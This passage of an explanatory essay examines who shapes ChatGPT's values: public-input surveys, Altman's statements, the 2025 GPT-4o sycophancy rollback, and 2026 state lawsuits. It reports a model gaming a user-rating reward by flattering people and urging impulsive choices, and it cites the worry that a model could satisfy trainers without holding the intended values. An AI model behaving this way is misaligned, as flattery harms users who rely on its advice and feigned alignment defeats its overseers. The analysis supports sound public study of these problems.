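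Incentives do matter when OpenAI judges its own limits. A chatbot that agrees with its users may please them and keep them coming back, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. But commercial pressure can also produce more restrictions. Altman had defended a plan to allow erotic conversations for adults as a matter of users' freedom, but OpenAI shelved it after objections, reportedly including some from investors. Dai's argument is therefore a good reason for outsiders to check OpenAI's decisions about limits, but a weaker reason to expect that those limits will always be too loose.

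### Whether developers can choose a model's values

Asking whose values an AI system should have assumes that somebody can give it those values. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged that assumption in a December 2022 essay. He observed that OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from producing offensive or dangerous answers, but within days users were getting them anyway. He concluded that the world's leading AI companies could not control their chatbots.

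Alexander blamed the training method. OpenAI rewarded good answers and could only hope that the model would draw the right general lesson, but the training could never cover every request. Trainers also wanted answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims could conflict. A model trained to avoid offence might evade plain facts. Alexander also worried that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn to satisfy its trainers without acquiring the values they meant to teach. An offensive chatbot does limited damage, but he thought the same lack of control would be intolerable in a much more powerful system.

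One of his readers replied in the comments that OpenAI could control the output by removing unwanted material from the training data. The reader said the company had chosen not to because it needed enormous amounts of text and did not want to pay people to review it all. This is a fair qualification, and it means that cost explains some of the failure. But somebody would still have to decide what to remove, and removing racist jokes from the training data would not teach a model how to weigh honesty against kindness.

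Brockman's admission fits Alexander's argument better than it fits Musk's. If ChatGPT did not reflect the values OpenAI intended, knowing whose values those were would not have told anyone how it would behave. In 2023, two of OpenAI's leading researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, went further. They wrote that current methods relied on human supervision and "will not scale to superintelligence", because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes the passage. As of late 2026, developers can shape everyday answers much more closely than OpenAI could in 2022, but alignment methods are still imperfect, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow its Model Spec.

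Altman could accept all of this and still think his question important. Dai, who had little sympathy for OpenAI's position, described the alignment of chatbots as difficult "both technically and normatively", and people can work on either difficulty without first solving the other. Developers with partial control still change how a model treats a great many people, as the fall in OpenAI's bias scores suggests. If training became reliable, the choice of values and who makes it would matter much more, because the people directing the training would get everything they intend, good or bad, rather than only part of it.

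## Who has decided since 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI promised the public some influence over default behaviour and hard bounds. It has since asked outsiders several times how its models should behave, but its own staff still approve every change to the Model Spec.

### Public input

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI systems democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides on an outcome by a transparent method. The company suggested discussion questions, such as how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes and how it should answer questions about the views of public figures. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. But OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it, "at least for now",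 and said that the answers mattered less than progress in the methods. The experiments therefore lacked the decision required by OpenAI's own definition, because the participants decided nothing about its models.

Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) described what they had learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to work out policies for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information. More than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported each resulting policy.

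This is some evidence that people who disagree about politics can still agree on rules for a chatbot. However, the team had designed its process to find such agreement. In each session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, but a majority vote overrode them. Other teams found that opinions could change from day to day, and that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI reported no change to its rules as a result of the grants, but it set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

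OpenAI then ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, it described a survey of similar size in much more detail in *Collective alignment* (2025). The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Researchers showed each person 5 to 20 invented requests on contentious subjects, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

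The 80 per cent figure probably overstates support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had likely affected how it interpreted the document. The model may have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned what people tend to like. OpenAI also chose the requests, and people who read the Spec itself might have objected to something that none of the requests raised.

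The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, some by hand and some with a reasoning model, and sent them to OpenAI's internal reviewers. They did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. One amendment that OpenAI adopted directly concerns requests like the Trump and Biden poems. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, reproduces the new wording, which allows political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or campaign, as long as it does not exploit people's particular characteristics to manipulate them. The earlier wording allowed "general persuasive political content" but did not specify that the subject made no difference.

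OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. In one of them, many participants wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company thought the risk of large-scale political targeting was too great. This was a reasonable ground for refusing, because participants had judged one conversation at a time, and a message that seems harmless alone may not seem so when a campaign sends a separate version to each of a million voters.

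A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards. The survey participants had no part in OpenAI's later decisions to announce the feature and then shelve it.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a public proposal the more authority the rule had in the Spec. Some caution is understandable, because the rules with the most authority deal with the most serious harms. But users can change many of the lower rules for themselves, so the public has the least influence over the rules that individuals cannot change.

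The company used material from the same survey again in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers in *CoVal*, many of them written by participants. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured both leaving out moral commentary and assessing the effects on women's equality. The researchers made a shorter list for each question by keeping up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For the Senegal question, they kept the criterion on equality and dropped the one against moral commentary. They acknowledged that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

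They then tested the criteria on 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project. When two answers scored differently, the people comparing them preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The criteria therefore reflect people's preferences to some extent, but are a weak guide to any one person's. The team released them as a research tool and announced no changes to the Spec.

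These exercises show that consulting the public sometimes changes OpenAI's rules, but not that the public can make OpenAI do something it would rather not do. To test that, the company could choose a contested default, let a representative group deliberate about it, and commit beforehand to adopting the group's decision.

### A governing document and a universal interview

Altman has imagined giving the public a much larger role. In a 2023 interview with ABC, he suggested that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions could write a "governing document" on what AI systems should and shouldn't do, which developers like OpenAI would follow. In May 2023, he told a US Senate committee that society as a whole should create an "alignment data set", a body of material for teaching human values to AI.

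The New Atlantis criticised the idea in its summer 2023 issue with a thought experiment about Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine drained a flooded coal mine in 1712. If Newcomen had called a summit of monarchs and peasants to decide how people should use his machine, the delegates could hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution, let alone agreed on how to govern it. The magazine argued that democratic deliberation is slow and works badly on problems that people have not yet met, and that people would have to reconcile their different wishes for AI before anyone could align AI with the result. It also said that Altman was putting himself in a position "to decide who will get to decide".

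The point about foresight applies most strongly to a document that nobody can revise. Participants in the Collective Dialogues sessions seem to have thought of this, since on average 85 per cent of them supported a clause requiring regular policy updates. Governments can also forbid uses they already object to without predicting everything else. The magazine's remark about Altman's own position is harder to answer, because companies keep training and releasing models under their own rules until governments agree on a document.

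In November 2024 Altman described another possibility to Debora Spar of Harvard Business School (Confino 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*). An AI would talk to every person for a couple of hours about their values, then work out what to do while accepting that it could not make everybody happy all the time. Altman called this a thought experiment. Interviewing everyone would avoid having to decide whom to invite to Newcomen's summit, but it would not settle how to combine the answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people want an AI to joke freely about religion and 40 per cent find such jokes deeply offensive. A majority vote would allow the jokes, but a method that gives weight to strong feelings might restrict them. Somebody has to choose the method before the interviews can produce a rule, and if the AI chooses it, the developer that trained the AI has influenced the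 choice.

### What users reward

A company can also learn what people want by watching how they respond to its product. OpenAI tried to make better use of such responses in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during fine-tuning. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. The result depends on the relative weight of each signal. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

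A user might write that he will leave his job tomorrow to sell an invention that nobody seems to want. If the model questions the plan, its answer may score well for accuracy but get a thumbs-down from the disappointed user, while an answer calling him brave may get a thumbs-up. If training gives these ratings more weight relative to accuracy, the second answer can score higher overall, and over many such conversations the model learns to approve of people's plans in general.

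OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

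The testers were right and the users' ratings were misleading, but users also helped to correct the mistake, so the episode doesn't clearly support leaving such decisions to the company. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up about the problem and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users' immediate ratings differed from what at least some users wanted on reflection. What was good for them may have differed from both, since people can be content with advice that harms them.

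A thumbs-up is also a poor substitute for the kind of choice Altman imagined in January 2023, in which people would write a few pages about their values. Someone who enjoys a compliment has not asked for a chatbot that always compliments them, or for everyone else to get one. The update changed the default for all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. The episode is therefore strong evidence against setting defaults by adding up users' reactions, and weaker evidence against letting people choose for themselves. It does show that a system designed to satisfy its users still needs a standard for what is good for them that doesn't come from their ratings, and OpenAI relied on its own standard when it withdrew the update.

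OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the change came from the buttons. To find out, it could train two versions that differ only in the signal from the buttons, give each to a separate group of users, and ask those users some months later whether the advice had helped them.

### Who answers for the result

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson pressed Altman on who had chosen ChatGPT's moral framework. Altman said OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and other people who had thought about the ethics of technology. He thought ChatGPT should reflect something like its users' collective moral view. When Carlson asked who had made the decisions, Altman did not want to single out employees. He said people should hold him responsible because he or OpenAI's board could overrule those decisions.

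Altman's answer was direct, but it gave the public no way to hold him responsible. Users could stop using ChatGPT but could not remove Altman or reverse his decisions. OpenAI also had no reliable measure of its users' collective moral view. Its best attempt was the survey of about 1,000 people who could read English.

In April 2026, shortly after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote in a blog post that "the democratic process" should remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* agreed with him but found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for some serious harms if it had not caused them recklessly or intentionally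 and had published safety reports.

Lobbying is part of democratic politics, as Platformer acknowledged, and a company can oppose a bad bill without opposing regulation. The Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with Altman's answer to Carlson, because it would have made it more difficult for people to hold OpenAI responsible in court.

Later that month, in *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that democratic processes should shape key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". He did not say which decisions OpenAI would hand over or to whom. He also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means giving users less freedom in return for more protection against danger. He promised to explain such changes but not to seek outside approval for them. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that any employee can propose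 a change to the Model Spec and that staff from a range of departments approve the final text.

*Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) compared the principles with OpenAI's conduct before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Months before the attack, OpenAI had flagged the gunman's conversations and banned his account but not told the police. Altman apologised to the town the day before he published the principles. OpenAI had used no public process to decide whether it should report what users tell its chatbot, which is a hard question about privacy and safety.

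Several US states have since sued OpenAI over its choices. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and alleges that Altman "has personally chosen" which features go into production. Altman had told Carlson to hold him responsible, and Florida is trying to do so in court. The state also wants civil penalties and a court order restricting the data that OpenAI collects from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

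On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion manipulate users into depending on it.

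OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system could be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on policies for the entire industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which printed the reply, noted that seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans. Texas, which also has a Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman later in 2026 (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California, which has a Democratic attorney general, has sued too. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported in November that it had accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

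The states and OpenAI explain sycophancy differently. OpenAI describes it as a training mistake that the company reversed within days. Internal documents could help a court decide between the two accounts. The states' account would be much stronger if the documents showed that staff knew agreeable answers made users dependent and kept the answers agreeable for that reason. Evidence that OpenAI merely failed to measure the problem would suggest carelessness instead.

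Even if the states won every claim, that would not settle whose values ChatGPT should reflect. The main claims concern deception and danger, so the courts don't need to decide how a chatbot should discuss religion or describe a president. But unlike the people who took part in OpenAI's surveys, a court can order the company to change its product.
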